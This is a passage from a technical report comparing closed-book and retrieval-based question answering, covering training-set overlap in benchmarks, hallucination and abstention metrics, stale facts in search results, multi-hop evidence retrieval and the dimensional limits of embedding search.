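| Closed-book T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Dense passage retrieval | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| BART with an index | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
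| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Closed-book BART got fewer than 1% of questions right when both the question and the answer were new. Its overall score of 26.5 is slightly lower than the score of the system that only looks up old questions. If a third of the test questions are repeats and BART gets two-thirds of those right, the repeats supply about 22 of its 26.5 points. When the same BART could retrieve passages from an index, it got 24.8% of the new questions with new answers right, so the passages account for nearly all of its ability to answer them.

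The largest T5 did better than BART, but it also lost most of its score on new questions with new answers. It had the highest score in the table on repeated questions but scored 9.4 on the new ones, where a T5 with about a fourteenth as many parameters scored 34.5 when given 100 passages to read. The largest T5 scored 36.6 overall, not 34.8, because its training also included the development questions.

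These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of repetition. As Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel point out, common answers such as countries and famous people are likely to occur in training, so answers that don't occur there tend to be rarer. Rare answers are harder for any system, and every retrieval-based system in the table also did worse on the questions with new answers. But on those questions dense passage retrieval kept almost half of its overall score and BART with an index more than half, while T5 kept about a quarter and closed-book BART 3%.

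T5 also did well on one set of new material, the WebQuestions items with new questions and new answers. It scored 22.0, compared with 22.2 for dense passage retrieval, 21.1 for BART with an index and 1.6 for closed-book BART. Questions in WebQuestions are short and mostly about well-known people and places, which probably appeared many times in T5's pre-training data. With 11 billion parameters, T5 could evidently answer such questions without retrieval.

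In the follow-up study *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021), Liu, Lewis and colleagues sorted the test questions by what was new about them. Some mentioned a person, place or work that no training question had mentioned. On such questions from Natural Questions, closed-book BART scored 3.4 and T5 12.6, compared with 37.7 for BART with an index. Other questions combined familiar parts in a new way. For example, the test set included a question about when the next episode of *Scandal* was coming out, and the training set included the same question about *Fairy Tail*. T5 scored 17.5 on these questions, and 63% of its answers to them were also answers to training questions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that T5 often gave the answer to a training question that merely looked similar.

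Search is also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. In the same study, the top 20 passages from dense retrieval contained the answer for 89.5% of repeated questions but only about 75% of new ones. The retriever had learned from the same training questions, so some of its accuracy on repeated questions came from that training.

Some repeated questions belong in the test, because people do ask search engines the same things in slightly different words. A model that has learned the answers to common questions will serve those users well, and for them T5's score of 77.2 on repeated questions is the relevant one. But that score measures how well T5 learned the question-answer pairs it was trained on, while people had attributed its overall scores to what it had learned from web text.

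### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

Wang and colleagues chose SQuAD for their test because they wanted to know where an answer could have come from. Every SQuAD question belongs to a Wikipedia passage, and only about 1% of test questions have a paraphrase in the training set. BART scored 1.5 on SQuAD, compared with 30.0 on WebQuestions, 24.9 on TriviaQA and 23.0 on Natural Questions.

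Some of that drop has nothing to do with memory, because many SQuAD questions make little sense without their passage, as Karpukhin and colleagues warn. Still, their system with keyword search, which also started without the passage, got 38.1% of SQuAD questions right. So a good share of the questions were answerable, and BART missed nearly all of those.

Wang and colleagues also looked at BART's 609 right answers on WebQuestions and found 604 of them among the training answers. This alone proves little, since BART may also have known those answers from pre-training. It is more telling that nearly nine in ten of all BART's answers to WebQuestions were training answers, compared with only about six in ten of the reference answers. Of the 233 answers BART gave that were not training answers, five were right, and all five consisted of words from the question and from training answers.

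BART might have failed on SQuAD because it had never stored the facts, or because it had stored them but couldn't use them. To find out which, Wang and colleagues copied the way a teacher has students learn a text, recite it, practise on some questions and then take an exam on others.

For the learning stage, they trained BART further on SQuAD passages with 30% of the tokens masked at random. For the recitation, they masked only the words that answered SQuAD's questions and asked BART to restore them. One passage describes how the broadcaster BSkyB bought Sky Italia in 2014, and BART had to fill in the company's name and the year. A restored span counted as correct only if BART also reproduced the words that followed it, up to the next gap or for ten tokens.

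| Passages learned | Spans recited before the extra training | Spans recited after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| 160 | 5.2% | 72.6% |
| 547 | 3.6% | 66.3% |
| 1,094 | 3.2% | 34.3% |
| 6,020 | 2.2% | 3.9% |

After extra training on all 20,279 passages, BART recited 2.7% of the spans, barely more than the 2.2% it recited before. Wang and colleagues conclude that BART has a weak capacity for storing facts. But a lack of room in its parameters probably isn't the reason. Each passage is a paragraph, so 6,020 of them contain a few million characters, or tens of millions of bits. BART could hold about 400 million bits even at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for less frequent facts. The training procedure seems a more likely cause, and a different procedure might have worked better.

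For the exam, they took the three smallest sets, where BART could recite most of the answers. BART had learned all the passages in these sets, and they fine-tuned it on questions about some passages and tested it on questions about others. Human judges, who accepted reasonable rewordings, marked 30% of the answers right in the set of 20 passages, 6.5% in the set of 160 and 6.9% in the set of 547. The 30% means little because that exam had only ten questions. The other two had 93 and 306. In the largest exam, BART got about 21 questions right, compared with the 15 or so it would have got without learning the passages.

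One passage gave "SoCal" as the usual abbreviation of Southern California. When Wang and colleagues asked BART for the abbreviation, it answered "Southern California".

Part of the trouble was that fine-tuning on questions damaged what BART had learned. Its recitation score fell from 72.6% to 10.9% on the 160 passages, and from 66.3% to 2.4% on the 547 passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have overwritten the facts, or may only have made BART produce short answers instead of restoring passages. They put markers around passages and questions to help BART tell the two tasks apart. With the markers, BART could still recite 51.4% of the spans in the 160 passages after fine-tuning, but it answered only 10.8% of the questions. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole explanation, because BART could restore many facts in their original sentences but couldn't produce them in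 reply to a question.

BART answered more questions correctly when Wang and colleagues trained it to write out the relevant passage before answering. Its share of right answers rose from 6.5% to 20.4% with 160 passages and from 6.9% to 11.8% with 547. Asked again about Southern California, BART wrote "often abbreviated SoCal" and then gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues add that the recited passage makes the answer easier to interpret. It does let a reader see what the answer rests on, but unlike a retrieved passage, which exists outside the model, it comes from the same parameters as the answer, so they could both be wrong.

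### From BART to much larger models

These experiments provide strong evidence about models of this size with this kind of fine-tuning. Closed-book BART answered very little that it hadn't learned from its question-answer pairs. T5 with 11 billion parameters answered more, mostly about familiar subjects.

Wang and colleagues went further, arguing that the much larger GPT-3 probably had the same basic problem. Their evidence was that its predecessor, GPT-2, did even worse than BART on their exam, getting about 1% of answers exactly right. But GPT-2 is far smaller than GPT-3, and T5's results had already shown that size matters. They also noted that GPT-3 did well on TriviaQA without fine-tuning, so practice questions can't have helped it. Its pre-training text may still have included the test questions, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Checking for this is much harder than comparing two lists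 of questions, because the text is so large and outsiders usually can't see it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison between reciting and answering with larger models, testing 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the text leading up to it, the model could either complete the sentence or immediately answer a question. It counted as able to recall the fact only if it correctly answered four questions without the surrounding text. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the original sentence. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

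GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Wang and colleagues' finding that BART could hardly store a few thousand paragraphs doesn't carry over to these models, but the gap between storing and recalling does, in a milder form. When they had to answer immediately, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. The scoring widens this gap a little, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. The leading models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points worse.

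When a model reasoned in writing before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but couldn't recall directly. This resembles BART's gain from reciting first, and it has the same limitation for a reader who wants evidence, because the reasoning comes from the model's own parameters.

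## Benchmarks of current models with and without search

The leading models of late 2025 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, but many professional questions concern facts that few web pages mention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models without search on 6,000 specialist questions, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The researchers, who work for the testing company Artificial Analysis, used an automated system to write the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and ran trials on leading models to keep the set hard.

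One question asks for the heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The grader, another language model, counts 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

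### Three measures of the same answers

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Wrong answers and abstentions lower accuracy equally, which is the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. A hallucination rate of 70% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 70% of the time, and otherwise abstains or gets the answer partly right. The rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

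A model can get a very low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Judging by its name, it has only about a billion parameters, so it is unlikely to have led by knowing more than the other models.

The net score combines knowledge and caution, but its zero point is also odd. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in 2025. The score also penalizes guessing fairly lightly. A wrong answer subtracts one point, and in Kalai and colleagues' formula a penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% confident. A model could give a hundred answers with 51% confidence, get 49 wrong, and still raise its score slightly.

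### Closed-book results from 2025 to late 2026

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but abstained more often, and had the best net score, 4.8.

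Scores rose quickly after that. By September 2026, the best accuracy was 67.2%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and the best net score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

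A different model leads on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The formulas make it possible to work out how often these models are wrong. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. It lacks the right answer to 32% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is

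$$\frac{22}{32} \approx 69\%$$

Artificial Analysis also published the hallucination rate with its September figures, so the same calculation can be checked there. An accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% give 23.8% wrong answers and a net score of 43.4, consistent with the leaderboard's 43.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are the net score and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy in percent, then

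$$A - 0.11\,(100 - A) = 54$$

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of the questions. Carbon therefore knows less than Fable 5.1, or at least answers less, but someone who has received an answer from it is in a better position. About 93% of Carbon's answers are right, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's, if partially correct answers are left out of both counts. None of the three published measures gives this percentage, though it is the one that a user with a closed-book answer in hand would want.

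Gemini 4 Argon's wrong-answer rate is only 4%, but its net score is no higher than the third-place score of 46, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

In two comparisons from September 2026, both on the old questions, the new model was more accurate than its predecessor, but the hallucination rate rose in one and fell in the other. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 percentage points more of the questions right than Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. By the formula, its wrong answers also rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Fewer wrong answers had meant fewer right ones in the Gemini case study for the *Nature* paper, but a developer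 can apparently improve both between two generations of models.

Repeated questions inflated the scores of T5 and BART but seem to matter little here. Part of the new question set is public and could end up in training data, but when version 1.1 came out, the average difference between a model's net scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models. The difficulty of the questions matters more. The researchers chose questions that were hard for leading models, so Fable 5.1's 22% error rate is a poor guide to how often it gets an ordinary question wrong.

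### FACTS

Google's FACTS benchmark, published in December 2025, has one part without search, called parametric, and one part with it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) based the 2,104 parametric questions on things that many users look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. They picked the least common topics, made sure that Wikipedia had each answer, and kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer without search.

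In the search part, all models use the same search engine to answer 1,884 other questions. One question is which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

The table gives percentages for six of the 15 models. "Wrong" is the percentage left after subtracting right answers and abstentions. In the parametric part, it includes any answers the grader could not decide on.

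| Model | Parametric: right | Abstained | Wrong | Search: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 |

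Claude 4.5 Opus scored 43 points higher on the part with search than on the part without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than one point higher. These differences don't measure how much search helped, because the two parts have different questions, selected in different ways, and many in the search part require joining several facts. The selection may also have affected some models more than others. For example, Cheng and colleagues discarded some search questions because Gemini could already answer them with search, which probably made that part harder for Gemini models than for other models.

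The table does support the weaker conclusion that a model with poor recall could come quite close to the leaders once it could search. Across all 15 models, the share of right answers ranged from 16% to 76% without search and from 60% to 84% with it. GPT-5 mini abstained from two-thirds of the parametric questions and got half of the rest wrong, but it answered more of the search questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

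Memory might still help a model search. The launch announcement for the specialist benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. In FACTS, the model with the best memory, Gemini 3 Pro, also did best with search, and needed fewer searches than most. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-best memory and was among the weakest with search, so a good memory isn't enough to do well with search.

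### Rare and recent facts

Measuring what search adds requires asking a model the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues did this while building the search part. They took questions about obscure subjects and described the subject indirectly, as in asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon. The Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The gain is small for questions that were supposed to need a search, which suggests that those models were not yet good at finding what they needed.

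*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from memory with answers that used retrieved passages, for both popular and obscure subjects. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, with each subject's popularity measured by the page views of its Wikipedia article. Larger models recalled more about popular subjects but hardly more about obscure ones, and retrieved passages helped most with the obscure ones. Those models are now very old, and recall has improved a great deal since, but Calderon and colleagues found that leading models in late 2025 still recalled popular facts better than obscure ones.

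The extreme case is a fact too recent to be in the training text. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models they tested were trained, such as a footballer's club, a company's latest quarterly revenue or a warning on a drug label. They asked the models whether claims giving either the current value or the outdated one were accurate, so guessing would be right about half the time.

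For this comparison, every model got the same ten search results for each fact, and could open the pages behind them. The page with the right answer was always among the ten, because the researchers inserted it in the 62 cases where the search engine had not ranked it that high. These are the percentages of claims that each model judged correctly:

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
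|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6 | 93.8 | 40.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0 | 93.1 | 42.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1 | 92.4 | 40.3 |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7 | 77.2 | 31.5 |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 47.6 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4 | 85.4 | 27.0 |

Luna is the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and the other models tested are open-weight. The gains are large, but Walters and colleagues chose facts for which the models' memory was bound to be out of date. For a fact that doesn't change, such as Roosevelt's birth year, the gain would be close to zero. The percentages also leave out abstentions, which were much more common without search. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a verdict on 194 claims without search and 385 with it, so search increased both the number of verdicts and their accuracy.

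The right page was always among the ten results, which makes the task easier than ordinary searching. But that can't explain the whole gain, because Luna did even better with OpenAI's own web search, where nobody had inserted the page. There it judged 97.5% of the claims correctly.

### Snippets and opened pages

A model can answer from snippets alone, the short page extracts that come with each search result, or it can open a page and read it. Using OpenAI's search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. In one of these, Walters and colleagues gave it the date, August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched once, got 18 results, and said he was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had been CEO since March 1.

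Across all seven model set-ups in the controlled test, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were stale (they gave the outdated value), compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The difference was much larger for sports, where 20.2% of the open-weight models' answers from snippets were stale, compared with 2.1% of those that cited an opened page, though the second figure comes from only 48 answers.

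The cited page also contradicted the answer more often in snippet-only answers (6.4%) than in answers that cited an opened page (2.3%). Walters and colleagues call such citations unfaithful. In this report's terms, they are failures of citation support, because the researchers checked only whether the page and the answer agree.

Some of the extra errors among snippet-only answers may be due to weaker models rather than to not opening a page. The share of cases in which a model didn't open a page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for qwen3-8b, which was also one of the smallest models and the least accurate on open questions.

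Snippets often mix old and new information. For sports, 72% of the result lists had the player's current club in a snippet, and 70% had the old one. For drug labels, the problem was instead that the snippets contained the new wording for only 5 of the 62 facts, so a model that doesn't open the label will rarely see it.

When an answer is wrong, its citations may still help a reader discover the mistake. On open questions where the prompt asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

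The error rates in this study are probably lower than in ordinary use. Most prompts required a final line with a verdict, usually with "cannot verify" as an option, and most users don't ask an assistant for such a line. In a separate check without search, adding this line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

Walters and colleagues also tested three models on 50 false claims that an athlete still played for his former club, presenting each one in three ways. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims. The totals vary because models sometimes returned an empty reply.

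| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The right page, placed in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Search helped gemma-4-31b. It also raised qwen3-8b's accuracy over all types of claim to 85%, but qwen3-8b accepted 16 false claims with search and only one without it. The low number without search may reflect how often the model gave no verdict more than its ability to identify false claims. When it did give a verdict without search, it was right only 58% of the time. With search, it accepted more claims, both true and false.

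The bottom row is better evidence for the value of reading than the comparison of snippets and opened pages, because the model and the claims stay the same. With the right page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b made almost no mistakes. In all 14 of its failures with search, gemma-4-31b had not opened a page. But qwen3-8b accepted 8 of the false claims even with the page in its prompt, so failing to read the page wasn't its only problem.

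To find out what happens in such cases, Walters and colleagues examined how the three models processed prompts with conflicting information. Each prompt gave a player's old club in a list of facts, followed by his current Wikipedia page, and asked which club he played for. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated the model's score for each club after every layer. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b wrongly answered with the old club, the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club stayed ahead. In all three models, the page had raised the new club's score, but not by enough. The researchers observed this pattern without intervening in the layers, so they can't say what causes it.

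Such failures may occur partly because the question is far back in the text by the time the model has read the page. Walters and colleagues tested models on a related task, finding the one outdated line in a list of facts. When they repeated the whole prompt after each opened page, the models corrected 41 of 157 failures.

In these tests the right page was always available. Ordinary search often returns passages that don't contain the answer, and these can mislead a model that would have done better without them. Mallen and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 answered 10% of all PopQA questions correctly from memory but wrongly with retrieved passages. It got only about 34% right from memory, so retrieval turned nearly three in ten of its correct answers into wrong ones. The top passage contained the answer in only 14% of those cases. The researchers got better results by retrieving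 only for less popular subjects and relying on memory for the rest.

Ideally, a model would abstain when its retrieved passages are no use. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sorting questions according to whether the retrieved text had enough information for a definite answer. The large models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With no retrieved text, Google's smaller Gemma model got 10.2% of the questions wrong, because it mostly abstained. With insufficient text it got 66.1% wrong, apparently because the irrelevant or incomplete passages made it more confident.

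Such an answer is worse for a user than an ordinary closed-book error because it comes with passages that look like evidence. Joren and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat. They combined the model's confidence with an automatic judgment of whether the passages were sufficient, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. The share of correct answers among those the system still gave rose by 2 to 10%.

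## Retrieval experiments on questions that need several facts

Search results are especially likely to be insufficient when a question needs several facts, because a search can find one and miss the rest. An example is the biology question that Yadav and colleagues used in 2021, which comes from QASC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with eight options each. Every question has two supporting facts, which a system has to find in a collection of about 17 million sentences.

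The question is which of the options has pores that RNA, a small molecule, can squeeze through, and the correct one is "eukaryotic cells". The answer follows from two supporting facts together. RNA can squeeze through pores in the nuclear membrane, and "Cells with a nuclear membrane are called eukaryotic."

A search with the question and the right option as the query easily finds the first fact, which repeats most of the question word for word. The second fact shares only "eukaryotic" and "cells" with the query. The term that links the two facts, "nuclear membrane", is in the first fact but not in the query, so a single search can't use it. BM25, the keyword formula, ranked the first fact at the top, followed by a sentence about RNA synthesis in eukaryotic cells, which matches "RNA", "eukaryotic" and "cells". Neither that sentence nor the next two results mentioned a nuclear membrane.

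A reader can't use the top two sentences to check the answer without already knowing that eukaryotic cells have a nuclear membrane. The sentences look like evidence for the right option because both are about RNA and one mentions eukaryotic cells, but they don't include the fact that would connect them.

Most QASC questions have this problem. One BM25 search put at least one supporting fact in its top two results for 56.0% of the questions, but both facts for only 5.5%. If finding one fact were independent of finding the other, a search that found the easier fact 51% of the time and the harder one 11% of the time would produce roughly these figures.

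### Searching again with the first fact

Yadav and colleagues' method uses the first fact to search for the second. It scores a sentence $J$ against a query $Q$ by aligning their words:

$$s(Q,J) = \sum_{m} \text{IDF}(q_m)\cdot \max_{k}\, \cos(q_m, j_k)$$

Here $q_m$ is a word of the query and $j_k$ is a word of the sentence. Each has a vector from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. For each query word, the formula finds the most similar word in the sentence and multiplies the similarity by the query word's rarity, then adds up the results. Unlike BM25, it gives partial credit for related words. When the collection is as large as QASC's, BM25 first picks a pool of sentences for the formula to score.

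The system keeps the ten best sentences and makes a new query from each one by adding the sentence's words to the original query. Words of the original query that the sentence doesn't cover get a weight of 2, and all other words get a weight of 1. After the first RNA fact, the uncovered words are "eukaryotic" and "cells", and the new query also contains "nuclear" and "membrane". Counting only exact matches and ignoring rarity gives these scores:

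| Sentence | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a nuclear membrane are called eukaryotic | 2 | 6 |
| Eukaryotic cells have three different RNA polymerases | 3 | 5 |

The supporting fact now scores higher, as it did in the actual system. The double weight helps keep the second search from returning a rewording of the first fact. A sentence that mentioned only RNA, pores and the nuclear membrane would match four words of the new query, as does the second supporting fact. With equal weights the two would tie, but with the double weight the supporting fact scores 6 and the other sentence scores 4.

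Each new query adds one sentence, so every option ends up with 20 candidate sentences, which form 190 possible pairs. The system ranks each pair $E$ by how much of the query it covers:

$$C(E) = \frac{1}{|t(Q)|}\sum_{w \,\in\, t(Q)\,\cap\, t(E)} \text{IDF}(w)$$

where $t(\cdot)$ is the set of distinct words in a text. Coverage can't settle the RNA question, though. The first fact and the sentence about RNA synthesis together cover every word of the query, and so do the two supporting facts.

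The pairs with the best coverage therefore go to RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, which reads both sentences together and can detect that both mention "nuclear membrane". Yadav and colleagues trained it to predict each pair's F1 score, which combines the fraction of the pair's sentences that are supporting facts with the fraction of the supporting facts that the pair contains. A pair with both facts scores 1, one fact scores 0.5, and neither scores 0. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa to judge sentences one at a time.

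The table shows how often the top two sentences contained the supporting facts, as percentages of QASC's development questions.

| Method | At least one fact | Both facts |
|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 56.0 | 5.5 |
| Two BM25 searches | 51.0 | 11.5 |
| Two searches, the second with new weights | 51.1 | 23.6 |
| The same, then RoBERTa ranks single sentences | 65.3 | 20.1 |
| The same, then RoBERTa ranks pairs | 65.1 | 30.5 |

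Ranking pairs of sentences instead of single sentences raised the share of questions for which the system retrieved both facts by about ten percentage points. The share with at least one fact hardly changed, so the gain comes from matching sentences that belong together. The gain almost disappears when the system may return ten sentences instead of two, with the two methods retrieving both facts for 45.3% and 44.4% of questions. The difference still matters to a reader, because checking two sentences is much easier than finding the right two among ten.

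These figures probably understate how often the retrieved sentences support the answer, because only the annotated facts count. In *Unsupervised Alignment-based Iterative Evidence Retrieval for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2020) describe a question about what oxygen and water can do to iron. The annotated facts are about rust turning metal orange. Their system instead retrieved the facts that oxygen dissolved in water oxidizes iron and that iron turns orange when it combines with oxygen. These would count as a miss even though they explain the answer well enough.

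High coverage of the query's words is weak evidence that a search has found the annotated pair. In the 2021 experiments, the top pair from the reweighted search contained about 79% of the query's words, almost as many as the annotated pair's 81%, but it matched the annotated pair for fewer than a quarter of the questions.

Better evidence led to better answers. The same answer model was 73.4% accurate with the singly ranked sentences and 78.6% accurate with the jointly ranked pair. The 2020 study also tested RoBERTa closed-book, without evidence, and it answered 20.5% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 12.5%. With two retrieved sentences, RoBERTa answered 71.5% correctly. Some of this gain may come from the test's design, because each search query includes one of the options, so how closely the retrieved text fits an option is itself a clue.

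An accuracy of 78.6% also means the system often chose the right option without both annotated facts. It may have found other good evidence, eliminated the other options, or used a shortcut, as models trained on multi-hop questions often do.

### Keeping later searches on the subject

A second search helps only if the first one found something useful. Earlier work by the same researchers shows what goes wrong when a system relies too much on either search.

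In 2019 they still used a single search. Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019), in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*, formed sets from the sentences that BM25 returned and gave each set the score

$$\frac{R}{1+O}\,(1+C_A)(1+C_Q)$$

where $R$ is the average relevance of its sentences, $O$ is how much they overlap, and $C_A$ and $C_Q$ are how much of the answer and the question they cover. One question was about which organ system the esophagus, liver, pancreas, small intestine and colon belong to. BM25's top two sentences largely repeated each other and left out the esophagus and the colon, while the set with the best score covered all five organs. But this method can only rearrange what one search has found. If the search misses the fact about eukaryotic cells, no ranking of sets will bring it back.

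The 2020 system searched repeatedly. Each new query used the words that the sentences found so far didn't cover. If few such words remained, the system added words from the sentences it had found. It stopped when the sentences covered the whole query or when a new sentence covered nothing more.

Yadav and colleagues also tried adding each sentence they found to the query in full. On MultiRC, a dataset in which the supporting facts come from a given text, this version scored an F1 of 54.1 with two sentences, while taking the top two sentences from one search scored 58.8. Searching again made the evidence worse because the extra words pulled the later search toward other subjects, which researchers call semantic drift. The version that searched for the missing words scored 64.2.

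Xiong and colleagues brought repeated search to vector indexes in 2020 with multi-hop dense retrieval. *HyCE-RAG* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind as using the evidence from one step to guide retrieval in the next. Later systems alternated searches with written reasoning, so that a language model could identify what was still missing. Given a passage about RNA and the nuclear membrane, a model can write that the next step is to find out which cells have a nuclear membrane, without using a list of options or a rule about uncovered words.

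### What one vector per passage can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that if vector search uses a single vector of fixed length for each passage, a large enough collection will contain combinations of passages that no query can clearly rank above the rest.

The theorem concerns $n$ passages and a search that returns the top $k$. As in dense passage retrieval, the score is a dot product, here of vectors with $d$ numbers and length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ passages there is a query that scores each of them at least $2\gamma$ higher than any other passage. Then

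$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof bounds the number of queries that fit in the space. Two different sets of $k$ passages each contain a passage that the other lacks. The query for the first set must score its own passage at least $2\gamma$ above the other one, and the query for the second set must do the reverse. This requires the two query vectors to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$th power of its radius, so there is room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ of them. Each set of passages needs its own query, which gives the bound.

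Weller and colleagues take a score gap of 0.2 as typical, which makes $\gamma$ 0.1. These are the smallest vectors that could then represent every combination:

| Passages in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever used 768 numbers per vector, and the largest vectors that researchers now use have around 4,096. A search for 1,000 passages at a time can therefore require more numbers than the vectors have. A question that needs two facts requires far fewer. For pairs among the 21 million Wikipedia passages in their index, the formula requires only 14 numbers. The bound is also lower if smaller gaps between scores are acceptable.

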